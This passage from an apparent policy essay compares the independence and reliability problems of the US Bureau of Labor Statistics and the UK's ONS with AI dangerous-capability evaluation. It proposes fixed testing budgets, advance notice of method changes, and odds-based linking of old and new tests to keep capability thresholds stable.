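*Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) describes the year after McEntarfer's dismissal. Trump nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. A longtime deputy ran the bureau until 7 August 2026, when the Senate voted 51–47 to confirm Brett Matsumoto, a career economist at the bureau. Hours earlier, the bureau had published its largest downward revisions since those that preceded McEntarfer's dismissal.

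There is no evidence that anyone manipulated the figures before or after she left, and the bureau kept publishing unwelcome ones. Its procedures probably helped. Career staff calculate the employment figures, and commissioners have customarily seen them only once they were complete, so replacing the commissioner doesn't give a president control of the number. Matsumoto has promised that career staff will approve any change of method and that the bureau will announce it in advance, with the supporting research. An AI company could likewise let its chief executive see a determination only after the interpreters had signed it.

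The damage to the bureau's capacity is more visible than any damage to its honesty. Many experienced staff left in the 2025 mass layoffs and resignations, and more than a third of senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. The bureau reduced its sample of consumer prices and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. A 43-day government shutdown prevented it from collecting the data for October's unemployment rate, the first monthly rate it had ever missed.

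The administration also plans to remove job protections from an estimated 50,000 federal employees who work on policy. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, told Reuters she feared the plan would include statisticians, even though they only produce numbers that others use to make policy.

Budget cuts could do more harm at an AI company than at a statistics agency. A smaller sample of prices makes an inflation figure less precise, but doesn't necessarily push it up or down. Cuts to elicitation make dangerous capabilities easier to miss, which favours release. A company could therefore get more convenient results by cutting its assessors' budget, without overruling them. Fixing a minimum testing budget in advance and publishing what the assessors actually spent would help.

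### Independent but unreliable

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) had strong legal protection from ministers, but its statistics still deteriorated. By 2023, its Labour Force Survey, which asks households about work, had become unreliable because too few people answered it. The government asked Robert Devereux, a former senior civil servant, to investigate. *Independent Review by Sir Robert Devereux KCB, June 2025* (Devereux, 2025) examined the office's performance and culture together.

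The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Systemic Review of Economic Statistics produced by ONS* says Devereux concluded that most of the problems came from ONS's own performance. An admirable interest in new methods and politically debated topics had distracted from less exciting core work. In the chapter *Economic statistics and ONS culture*, he wrote that some leaders preferred to describe people who raised warnings as "lacking in accountability", and that he wasn't surprised so many experienced senior leaders had left.

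MPs reached similar conclusions. PACAC's *ONS on path to improve reputation but must learn from past failures* (2026) describes a toxic culture at senior levels and criticises the Authority's board and the Cabinet Office for failing to act. The Authority's chair and the National Statistician stepped down during the inquiry, and the government appointed André Loranger as National Statistician in September 2026.

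The leaders who dismissed these warnings had a stake in the programmes they had chosen to fund, even though they had no need to please a minister. An independent AI evaluator could become attached to its own tests in the same way. *Devereux review highlights ‘deep seated issues’ at ONS* (Dunton, 2025) reports that Devereux recommended separating the job of National Statistician from that of running the organisation, and that the Authority and the Cabinet Office agreed. PACAC's *UK Statistics Authority accepts Committee findings in full* (2026) reports that the Authority accepted the MPs' findings in November 2026, and that it and the government promised to revisit the leadership structure.

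The survey still has problems. EconoTimes' *UK Survey Improvements Likely Raised Employment Growth Estimates Temporarily* (2026) reports that the survey's October 2026 results showed an annual rise of 314,000 employees, whereas payroll records pointed to a fall of 92,000. The ONS thinks improvements to the survey probably raised its estimates of employment growth temporarily, so some of the apparent change in the labour market may have come from better measurement.

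AI assessors face the same difficulty when they improve their elicitation and a new model then scores higher than an old one. To find out how much of the gain comes from the model itself, they have to retest the old model with the new tools.

The ONS has at least been open about the conflict. McKeown and Ayoubkhani (2026), in *Building a clearer picture of the labour market by integrating survey and administrative data*, describe early research that links survey answers to tax records to find out who isn't responding, and repeat the office's advice to consult administrative data when judging changes in employment. The ONS could compare its survey with payroll records. A company with only one test of a dangerous capability has no second measure to compare it with, and may not notice when the test fails.

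### When the test wears out

Price statisticians also measure something that keeps changing. People stop buying DVD players and start paying for streaming, so the ONS updates its basket of goods and services every year, but the 2% inflation target stays the same. The ONS prices the old and new baskets for the same month and joins the two series at that month.

AI companies could separate the capability threshold from the test in the same way. A threshold such as "significant help" to someone making a biological weapon can last for years, while the tests for it may need replacing every few months. A board or public body could therefore set the threshold without approving every new test. But each new test needs a new indicative threshold, the result that suggests the capability threshold has been reached, and a careless choice could make the capability threshold much easier or harder to reach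 in practice.

Giving both tests to the same older model links their scores. Suppose the model solves 60% of the old hacking tasks and 30% of the new ones. Its odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, fall from 60/40 = 1.5 to 30/70, or about 0.43. By this measure the new test is 3.5 times as hard. The old threshold of 70% corresponds to odds of 70/30, or about 2.33. Dividing by 3.5 gives odds of about 0.67, or a success rate of 40% on the new test. A company that kept its threshold at 70% on the new test would make it much harder to reach.

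This calculation assumes that the new test is harder by the same factor for every model, which will be only roughly true. It also stops working once the older model solves everything. Astra's 100% on ExploitBench doesn't show how far the model's abilities exceed the test's difficulty. Assessors therefore need to introduce a new test while models still fail some tasks on the old one.

The notice period also has to change. Notice of three monthly reports is reasonable for a price index, but an AI developer may release a new model in that time. Assessors could instead give notice one model ahead, announcing a change before they see any results from the model it will affect. If they discover a serious fault during testing, they could follow Directive No. 3's rule for unforeseeable changes and explain the change as soon as they know about it. They should also publish results under both the old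 and new methods, as OpenAI did when it replaced two of Astra's biology tests.

Even with these rules, the choice of link leaves room for motivated interpretation. Suppose another older model solves 50% of the old tasks and 15% of the new ones. Using it as the link puts the new threshold at about 29% instead of 40%. A new model that solved 35% of the new tasks would reach the threshold under one calculation but not the other. The assessors should therefore choose the linking models before testing the new one, and if the links give different thresholds, a rule-out standard would require them to use the lower one.
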